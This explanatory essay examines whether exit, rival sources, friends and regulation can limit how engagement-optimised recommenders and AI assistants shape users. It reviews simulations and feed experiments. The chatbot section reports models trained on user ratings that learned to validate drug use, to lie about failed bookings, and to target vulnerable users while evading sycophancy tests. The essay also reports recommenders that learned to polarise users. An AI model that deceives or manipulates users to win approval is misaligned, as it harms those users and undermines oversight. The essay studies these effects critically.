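# Outside checks on AI influence when AI mediates most information

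## How AI systems shape their users, and what could hold that in check

Many AI systems are feedback-optimised, meaning that companies adjust them to get more of some reaction from users. An older example is the feed algorithm, the software that picks and orders the posts or videos a platform shows each user. Its operator counts clicks, likes or minutes watched, and changes the algorithm to raise the count. A newer example is the AI assistant, a conversational system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions, gives advice or acts for its user. Its developer may tune it to get more thumbs-up ratings, heart emojis or people who come back the next day.

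People's reactions steer AI systems, and the worry is that these systems can change those same people. AI shaping means a lasting change in a person's beliefs, preferences or habits that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone intended it. A common reply is that people are not confined to a single system, since they can leave, read something else, talk to their friends and pass laws. The strength of that reply depends partly on how the shaping happens.

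### The feedback loop

An AI system shows a person something, and the person reacts by clicking, rating, replying or leaving. Training then adjusts the system to make whatever got a good reaction more likely. By the next round, the person may have changed a little, partly because of what they saw last time.

The feedback loop between an AI system and its users can be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, uses its users' responses as a training signal for its coding model and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

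An example with invented numbers shows how an app can get more clicks by changing what its user likes. Suppose a video app shows Maya one clip each evening. On six evenings in ten she is in the mood for comedy, on three for football, and on one for neither. The app cannot detect her mood, and she clicks only when the clip matches it. Showing comedy every night gets about 60 clicks in a hundred evenings. But suppose twenty evenings of football clips would make her a fan, who is in the mood for football nine evenings in ten. Showing football every night then gets 6 clicks over the first twenty evenings and 72 over the remaining eighty, for a total of 78.

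An app tuned to win the next click shows Maya comedy, because she is more likely to click on it (0.6) than on football (0.3). An app tuned for total clicks over a hundred evenings shows her football, as it would over any period longer than forty evenings. By the end she is easier to predict, but not necessarily happier or unhappier. Judged by her original tastes, the football schedule is a poor one, because it would have suited her on 30 evenings, compared with 60 for comedy. The example assumes that twenty evenings of football can make her a fan, which is a claim about people that arithmetic cannot prove or disprove.

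### The theory of long horizons

Researchers first worked out this idea for recommender systems, using simulated users. The concern arose from reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that can reward a sequence of actions for its total payoff. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender trained this way might learn to alter its users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans defined the concern in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first posted in 2021).

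"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" represents the recommendation problem as a causal diagram. A recommendation can earn a click directly. It can also change the user's interests, which affects later clicks and the reward they bring. If a recommender can raise its expected reward through that second path, user tampering is "learnable". The test for whether a particular system "exploits" it compares the strategy that training produced with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the system exploits tampering.

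The simulation had five users and three sources of political articles, left-wing, centrist and right-wing, with 30 recommendations to each user. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's, up to a maximum of 75%. The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which few of them clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to shift the centrist user's preferences under this rule, so it showed that user centrist articles.

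A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whatever had done best, scored about as well. Polarising people was therefore hardly necessary for a good score, yet repeated training runs still produced that strategy. But Kasirzadeh and Evans had hand-coded the rule by which their simulated users became polarised, basing it on field research on social media. The simulation is good evidence that an algorithm will learn to exploit such an effect if it exists, but gives no evidence of how strong the effect is in real people.

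People's tastes change even without a recommender system, so showing that a system changed them requires a baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses the "natural preference shift", which is how the same users' preferences would have changed if a recommender had picked items at random. This is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Random picks also influence users, and the researchers offered them as an approximation of a case they could not simulate, in which users have access to all content and full control over how their own tastes develop.

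In their model, tastes and items are both directions, and engagement measures how closely they line up. Users with some tastes choose less randomly, which makes those tastes more valuable to the recommender, as football was in Maya's case. The table shows total engagement per simulated user, measured first by the tastes users had at the time and then, for the same items, by two other measures.

| Yardstick | Tuned for immediate engagement | Tuned for the long run | Long run, with a penalty for shifting users |
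|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes users began with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scored highest on the first row, the only one that ordinary engagement figures capture, but fell far behind on the other two. The penalised version had about 30% less engagement and did far better on both outside measures. The short-sighted system also shifted users, though less, so shortening the horizon would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen a set-up in which the incentive would appear, and that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

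Neither simulation tests the reply that people can turn elsewhere, because the simulated users cannot quit, read a rival source or be persuaded by a friend. Kasirzadeh and Evans leave preferences that change through outside effects to future work. Running the loop without any outside influence is a reasonable way to isolate an incentive, but the results are a poor forecast of that incentive's effect.

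*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), added one of the missing pieces by letting simulated users leave when they saw too little they wanted to click. A system explicitly rewarded for clicks on extreme content lost 18% of its users, compared with 15% for an ordinary trained system. Centrist users were more likely to leave the polarising system, and about half did, because it showed them so much they disliked while moving them toward either extreme. But users who came to enjoy the new content had no reason to leave, since nothing in the model made anyone leave over a change in their own beliefs.

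### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

The argument also applies to assistants. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that an assistant optimised for engagement may validate a judgment it should challenge, and over many conversations may shift its user's preferences toward ones it can satisfy more easily. The first detailed experiments, however, found a cruder and faster effect.

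In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small language models that already had safety training and trained them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the models were encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful validation. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, often failed to detect the behavior. When the researchers used a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying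 but began talking customers out of the trip.

Most of the harm came from training on only one or two exchanges, so a long horizon wasn't needed. Training on up to ten exchanges didn't clearly make it worse, perhaps because training became unstable. The experiments measured what a model will do for approval, with language models playing the users who gave it. They did not test for shaping in the sense used here.

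A model can target particular users only if it can tell them apart. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when it cannot. The researchers trained a model on simulated users, varying only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and the community votes. For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the model became three to four points more likely to side with posters whom the community had found at fault. With no validation-seekers, that rate did not change from its starting level. Explicitly asking for honesty made little difference, with a rise of 11 points for posters who did so and 13 for those who did not. The wishes of some users can therefore affect the advice everyone gets, including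 people who asked for the opposite.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from real users, who give them to about one message in a thousand. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained version drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone grew more cheerful and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began saying "bye" at odd moments, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. The training led the chatbot to end conversations early, which shows that such training does not always find the most effective way to keep people talking.

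According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

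These cases establish the first three steps of the loop by showing that developers train live products on real users' reactions and that the products change as a result. The fourth step is lasting change in the user, and the evidence for it comes from a separate experiment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations shifted participants' moral values in a particular direction and that the shift persisted. No study described here follows both an assistant trained on its users' reactions and those same users months later, so the link between the two remains an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

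### Four outside checks and what they need

An outside check is anything beyond an AI system's control that can prevent, reveal or reverse the system's shaping of a user. Four candidates come up often. Exit means quitting a system or switching to another. Competing sources include newspapers, books, search engines and rival assistants. Social ties are the friends, relatives and colleagues who may disagree with a user or notice that the user has changed. Regulation covers what legislators, courts and public agencies can require of developers. A developer's own testing also technically meets the definition, but the developer also chose which user reaction the system is optimised for.

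A check can prevent a change in users, reveal it or reverse it, and a check that does one of these may not do the others. A law against training on certain reactions could prevent a change without anyone ever seeing it. A sister who remarks that her brother has started to sound like his chatbot reveals a change, but he may carry on regardless. It is harder to be sure that a change has been reversed. OpenAI's rollback restored the earlier model within about a day, but withdrawing a model does not in itself undo a quarrel it encouraged or a belief it confirmed.

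An outside check on AI influence, such as a friend's second opinion, works only if people can reach it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. About a quarter of the patterns of heavy dependence they found involved people whose other support had collapsed, whether estranged, absent or rejected.

A check also has to be independent of the system, meaning its errors and biases have different sources from the system's. The plea for honesty in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues does not meet this requirement, because the user makes it to the same model whose judgment has worsened. A second assistant trained on the same kind of approval might also fail to meet it, though less obviously.

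A check also depends on someone noticing that it is needed. Optimists can point to Jackson and colleagues' observation that people trying to get things done are "less forgiving" than a benchmark, so they in effect report each trick a model learns as a bug. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but much less plausible for beliefs. Fewer than one in a thousand of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied risked severely distorting users' picture of reality, but users gave above-average approval to the exchanges that carried a moderate or severe risk. Among people who sent messages the assistant wrote for them and then said how it went, many regretted it at once. Among those who took up a conspiracy theory with the assistant's encouragement, most still believed it. Each group had only around fifty cases, and the transcripts would not show whether someone changed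 their mind later. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if people notice a bad outcome far more readily than a change in themselves.

Some people think the danger is modest because users have always had somewhere else to turn. They argue that rivals, friends and lawmakers have limited what social media platforms could do to their users, and will limit AI assistants too. Others respond that these checks worked because all three groups got their information elsewhere. They worry that once AI systems select, summarise or rewrite most of the information that reaches these groups, the checks may all weaken at the same time.

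## The case that outside influences limit platforms, tested on social media

Optimists argue that the four checks all limit a platform's influence: users can leave, they hear from other sources, the people around them correct them, and the law restrains the company. They conclude that the platform's net influence on its users stays small, whatever its algorithm might do to someone with no other contact with the world.

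The premises are that outside checks exist, but the conclusion follows only if those checks are strong relative to the platform's influence. Measuring their strength would require varying the checks themselves, which the large feed experiments do not do. Researchers have instead tested the conclusion by changing what people see on a platform and recording how far their opinions move. When opinions barely move, optimists infer that the checks are the cause.

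Political scientists have mostly defended the premise that other sources limit a platform's influence. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) altered people's feeds and found no change in their attitudes. They suggested that political news is a fraction of what people see on Facebook, that even a large shift there may be small compared with everything else they read and hear, and that persuasion is hard, perhaps especially during a contentious presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the posts that a Russian organisation aimed at American voters in 2016. Users saw those posts millions of times, but that may be little compared with the other political content they saw.

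Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also treated such findings as reassuring. Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that the company reads too much into them. Iyer had worked at Meta for more than four years on the company's effects on society.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the designs and results. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People with this feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing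 side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

After about three months, the researchers found no significant difference in opinions on issues, knowledge of the news, voter turnout or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the political news they saw but not their polarisation. In a third experiment, from late September to late December, Nyhan and colleagues cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they had committed in advance to measuring.

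The chronological feed also gives some evidence of what people do when a platform becomes less appealing. Participants given that feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. They could leave, as the optimists' first premise holds, but they went to other services whose feeds are also optimised using feedback.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. A more serious problem is that the experiments were limited in what they could show, even without Meta's influence. This became clear only when other researchers tested the effect of switching an algorithm on.

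### YouTube recommendations, real and simulated

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos. The researchers adjusted the mix of YouTube's real recommendations so that some participants always got two videos from each side of the debate, while others got three that leaned the same way as the video they had just watched and one that leaned the other way. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

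The slanted mix raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12, but it hardly changed people's policy views. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, and most groups showed none. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where views shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

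The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" that critics of YouTube describe, in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and those whose sequence grew more extreme ended up with much the same views as those whose sequence stayed level. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now falls on people who blame algorithms for polarisation, but accept that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group. Small average shifts also need careful interpretation, since a shift of 0.04 on their scale would result if 16% of people moved one step on each of its five-point questions.

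Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts replay the watch histories of real people, deliberately oversampling heavy viewers of far-right content. For each person, the accounts watched the same 60 videos, then one continued with the person's history while the others watched what YouTube recommended. The accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real person, and the gap was widest for the most partisan histories.

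In another experiment, an account watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Within roughly 30 more videos, its sidebar suggestions looked just like a moderate viewer's. The researchers call this delay the recommender's "forgetting time". The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90.

These results, from YouTube in early 2023, support the idea that people can soon change what the platform recommends by watching different things. But the accounts switched to different videos because the researchers had programmed them to. A person whose tastes had been shaped by the recommendations might not want to switch, and the thirty-video figure doesn't measure how quickly such a person would recover.

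The findings also apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube made large changes to its recommendations. YouTube says these changes cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that earlier versions did radicalise people and that YouTube fixed the problem in response to criticism. If so, outside criticism worked and partly explains the later null results, which is about the best evidence in this literature for the optimists' case. It would also mean that the current system will stay mild only if outside pressure continues.

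*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long experiment with 2,142 real YouTube users. For some participants, a browser extension played balanced news videos in a hidden tab, so that YouTube began recommending more news. These participants watched more news, and continued to after the extension stopped. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no observable effect on what they watched. The extra news did not change people's polarisation, political participation or accuracy about facts. But AI influence includes effects on habits as well as opinions, and in this experiment changing the recommendations altered a habit when openly appealing to users did not.

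### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In Meta's chronological-feed experiment, researchers took the algorithmic feed away from people who had been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did the same on X, formerly Twitter, and also gave the algorithmic feed to people who had been using a chronological one. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Of the American users in the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

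In the summer of 2023 the researchers, working without X's cooperation, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table gives percentages for the four resulting groups, before any statistical adjustment.

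| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president favorably | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
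| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) in a conservative direction. The effect of switching it off was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

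Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their affective polarisation, and the estimates were precise. Views about recent events and which issues matter most were easier to move than party loyalty. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to be sure.

To find out why the two directions differed, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen on each feed. On the algorithmic feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often than on the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

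People who switched the algorithm on began following some of the conservative activists it showed them. As a result, even their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, a list the algorithm had helped to build.

The table fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. On the question about Ukraine's president, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. This evidence is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

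The same problem affects the asymmetry as a whole. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the two directions were tested on different kinds of user. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to resemble each other on such traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the algorithm. The direction and size of the effect may also be specific to X under Elon Musk, its owner at the time.

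Even with those caveats, the result poses a problem for the view that outside influences limit platforms. Participants could still read newspapers and argue with friends throughout the seven weeks, yet their views shifted. Leaving a platform may do more than turning off its algorithm, since a person who leaves also loses the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another experiment, deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

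### Re-ranking hostile posts

Affective polarisation did not change in the Meta experiments or in the one by Gauthier and colleagues, but it does respond to a more targeted change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the feeds of 1,256 X users shortly before the 2024 US election. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party and support for political violence. A browser extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed for some participants and added such posts for others.

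The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. On a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the other party, people who then saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers estimated that each shift equaled about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but surveys after the experiment showed no lasting difference. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most would have had no reason to leave, complain or ask a friend what had happened.

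A larger and longer experiment produced a similar result. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Some of the algorithms favored constructive posts, and one added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five algorithms reduced the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees over six months. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

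Feeds can therefore change this kind of feeling slightly. Earlier studies may have found no effect partly because of which change the researchers made to the feed. A chronological feed reduces some hostile posts but adds others, whereas Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted the posts they suspected of affecting people's feelings.

### From small effects to effective checks

The effects in these experiments are mostly small, and some are too small to detect. That isn't necessarily evidence that outside checks limit platforms' influence.

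To conclude from the Meta experiment that Facebook's algorithm has no political influence, one must assume that any influence would wear off within three months of the algorithm's removal. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of internal documents, objected that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The result from X supports her reasoning, although it involves followed accounts rather than groups. She also noted that before the election Meta was using some of its most aggressive protections against extreme posts, so the algorithm tested may have been unusually mild.

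The null result from switching off the algorithm could therefore mean that the algorithm never changed anybody much, or that it changed people earlier and the change lasted. The second explanation would count against the checks, because newspapers, friends and other outside influences would have had years to reverse the change and failed to.

Slow change is harder still to test. The researchers on the Meta project said their results did not account for the "cumulative effects" of years on social media, according to Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*. Suppose, hypothetically, that a slanted feed moves a viewer by 0.01 a month on the policy scale that Liu and colleagues used, which is less than their experiments could reliably detect. The effect over five years depends on how much of the accumulated shift lasts from each month to the next.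 If all of it lasts, the total is 0.60, more than half the length of the scale. If 95% lasts, the total levels off near 0.20, and if only half lasts, it never exceeds 0.02.

Rival sources and candid friends would work largely by lowering that survival rate. A 23-minute session is too short to measure it, but longer experiments can partly do so, and their results give the optimists some support. Six months of altered feeds in the experiment by Stray and colleagues produced a shift no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues saw after a week. If effects simply accumulated, we would expect a larger shift after six months. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different algorithms and measured somewhat different things, and Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones.

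Experiments on individuals also miss influence that spreads through a whole society. Suppose an algorithm rewards divisive posts, so politicians and publishers produce more of them. The added divisiveness reaches people with an altered feed and people with an ordinary one, through television and conversation as well as the platform, so its effect drops out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. If a platform had made everyone 5 degrees colder toward the other party by changing public life, and 1 degree colder through their own feeds, an experiment on individuals would find only the 1-degree effect.

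Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that the Meta feed experiment did not cover changes in what people choose to post. Their own study found that people felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading tweets picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues leave open whether this reaction lasts. Stray and colleagues likewise note that their design cannot capture what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, though they expect the benefit would be larger.

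Iyer and Schroeder think the largest effects may come through politicians and publishers. They also point out that no one can assign entire communities to spend years with or without a platform, so the size of the society-wide effect is unknown. It could even be in the opposite direction. For example, public alarm about social media may have made some people warier of what they read there.

Even if feeds have only a small effect on opinions, that would not show that outside checks limit them, because the feeds' influence may have been weak to begin with. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants answered questions straight after watching videos, before any friend, newspaper or court could intervene. Their opinions therefore held steady either because the recommendations had little influence or because of the views they already held, which other sources may have helped form. One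 finding suggests that the recommendations had little influence. When the researchers chose the first video for moderate participants, showing a conservative one instead of a liberal one sometimes shifted opinions by two or three times the smallest algorithmic effect they could reliably detect. The videos could persuade people, but rearranging the suggestions did little. Liu and colleagues suggest that viewers who can choose tend to avoid the videos most likely to change their minds.

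The month-long YouTube experiment partly tests the premise about other sources. If a steady supply of news keeps people's opinions stable, the participants who had been getting the least news should have changed their opinions the most. Yu and colleagues found no such pattern. This is weak evidence, because balanced news is a mild treatment and participants may have been following the news elsewhere.

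A better test would give people the same feed and vary their access to rival sources, or to friends who disagree with them. It would also include people outside the United States, since the feed experiments all used American participants. Many of them were studied close to a presidential election, when political messages from other sources are hard to avoid. If other sources do limit a platform's influence, they are more likely to do so under those conditions.

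The reason feeds changed few minds matters for AI assistants. If re-ordering posts is a weak way to persuade people, the feeds' record is no reassurance about a system that persuades more effectively, as a chatbot in conversation may. If outside checks limited the feeds' influence, the record is reassuring only while those checks remain in place.

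## How much information AI assistants carry, and how strongly they persuade

If an AI assistant carries only a small part of what people read and hear, newspapers and friends can contradict it as easily as they contradicted Facebook. The worry is about a world where AI systems mediate most information, by selecting, summarising, answering from or rewriting it before it reaches a person. How much that would matter also depends on how well assistants persuade, because a system that changed no minds would need few checks even if it carried everything.

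### Three depths of mediation

At the shallowest level of mediation, an AI system selects sources. Someone who asks an assistant about a new medicine might get links to five articles and read each one as its author wrote it. She can spot mistakes in those articles, but she can't tell from them whether the assistant left out a sixth that disagrees with all five. Feed algorithms and search rankings have selected sources for years, so if selection alone counts as mediation, AI systems were already mediating most of what many people read online before chatbots became popular.

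An assistant mediates more when it answers in place of the sources. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, leaving people fewer chances to judge how far to trust the result. If two articles about the medicine disagree, someone who reads only the assistant's answer won't find out unless the assistant mentions it.

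AI mediates communication most deeply when it rewrites what people say to each other. Suppose a man asks his brother whether to leave his job, and the brother has an assistant draft the reply. The man thinks the opinion comes from someone who knows him, but it may be the assistant's.

A definition of AI mediation has to handle cases like Ruth, an imaginary user who asks an assistant about everything but always opens the sources and reads them. If we count questions, the assistant mediates all of her information, but it does little more than select her sources. She keeps much of the protection that competing sources offer, and she could find out what the assistant leaves out by occasionally searching without it.

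Daniel has never used an AI assistant, but his friends and the reporters at his newspapers all do. A survey of AI use would count him as unaffected. Suppose he hears from two newspapers and three friends that a proposed local tax would close small shops. If all five took the claim from the same assistant, he has only one source, and their agreement is little evidence that it is true. He also can't avoid the assistant's influence by quitting it, because he doesn't use it. But if both reporters had read the proposal themselves and used an assistant only to tidy their sentences, he would have two independent readings of it.

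A useful definition therefore traces information back to its origin. AI mediates most of a person's information on a subject if an AI system supplied or changed the substance of more than half of it at any point between the people with first-hand knowledge and that person. Ruth's information does not meet this definition. Daniel's meets it in the first version of the tax story but not in the second. The number of separate systems also matters, since friends who rely on five unrelated assistants would protect Daniel better than friends who share one.

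### What surveys show about use

No survey described here measures how much information AI assistants carry. Most ask people whether they did something in the past week, so someone who asked an assistant one question counts the same as someone who asked a hundred.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, runs two of the main surveys. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon, who co-wrote the report, summarises the results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) and compares them over time for the six countries with earlier data. According to fg-zettelkasten's reading notes on the survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), about 2,000 people per country took it online in August and September.

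The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report is broader, with almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter on assistants is *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The Pew Research Center also surveyed US adults from 24 to 30 August 2026. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, and Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, report the findings.

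| What people reported | 2026 | 2025 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI assistant in the past week | 51% | 34% | Six countries |
| Used generative AI to get information in the past week | 38% | 24% | Six countries |
| Used it for advice in the past week | 20% | – | Six countries |
| Saw or used an AI answer in a search engine in the past week | 57% | – | Nine-country survey |
| Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10% | 7% | Digital News Report |
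| Named chatbots as their main source of news | 1% | – | Digital News Report |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 9% | US adults |
| See AI summaries in search results often or extremely often | 59% | 45% | US adults |

The second row sets an upper limit on how many people could get most of their information through their own use of assistants. In the six countries, 62% of people did not report using generative AI to get information in the past week. That leaves at most 38%, and the true share is probably far lower because many people ask only occasionally. When Simon and his colleagues asked what people used it for, 24% of all respondents said they had researched a topic and 18% said they had asked factual questions.

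Almost nobody gets most of their news from AI. In the Digital News Report, 1% of respondents call chatbots their main news source. According to Haner's figures, 1% of Americans prefer to get news from chatbots, and 65% never get news from them.

Search engines are different because people see AI answers there without choosing to. They can read the summary at the top of the page instead of the articles it draws on, although few would think of themselves as consulting an assistant. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its summaries for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. Eddy also cautions that the rise in the American figure may partly reflect people noticing the summaries more.

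Daniel's situation is the hardest to measure. Across the nine countries, 24% of people had seen a label in the past week saying that AI had helped make some content, and 20% had seen an AI-written bullet-point summary of a news story. Those figures include only what readers noticed, so they leave out a reporter who asked an assistant for background and never mentioned it, or a friend who passed on an assistant's answer as his own.

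### Who depends on assistants most

People who get news from chatbots tend to have plenty of other news. In the Digital News Report, 19% of those extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those not very interested. Use also differs by age, at 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. The link with interest supports the optimists' view, since the heaviest users are also well placed to notice when a chatbot gets a story wrong.

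The Reuters Institute asked people in 45 markets how they use chatbots for news, and 33% of users had asked one to assess the reliability of a news source. An assistant that answers such questions affects how much weight people give to the news sources it competes with.

Advice raises a different problem because newspapers don't cover personal questions, such as whether a particular woman should forgive her sister. The other sources of advice on such questions are mostly friends and relatives, and Sharma and colleagues found that some heavily dependent users of Claude had none to turn to. If the condition already holds for anyone, it probably holds for people like these on personal matters, and it probably does so well before it holds for a whole electorate.

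Most people who rely on AI assistants trust them. Across the nine countries, 76% of people who had used AI for advice trusted its answers, as did 75% of those who had asked factual questions and 72% of those who had used it for news. But they seem to use it for convenience rather than because they trust it. Simon reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, while only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. If people keep using AI for convenience despite knowing about the errors, a decline in reliability may not drive many of them away.

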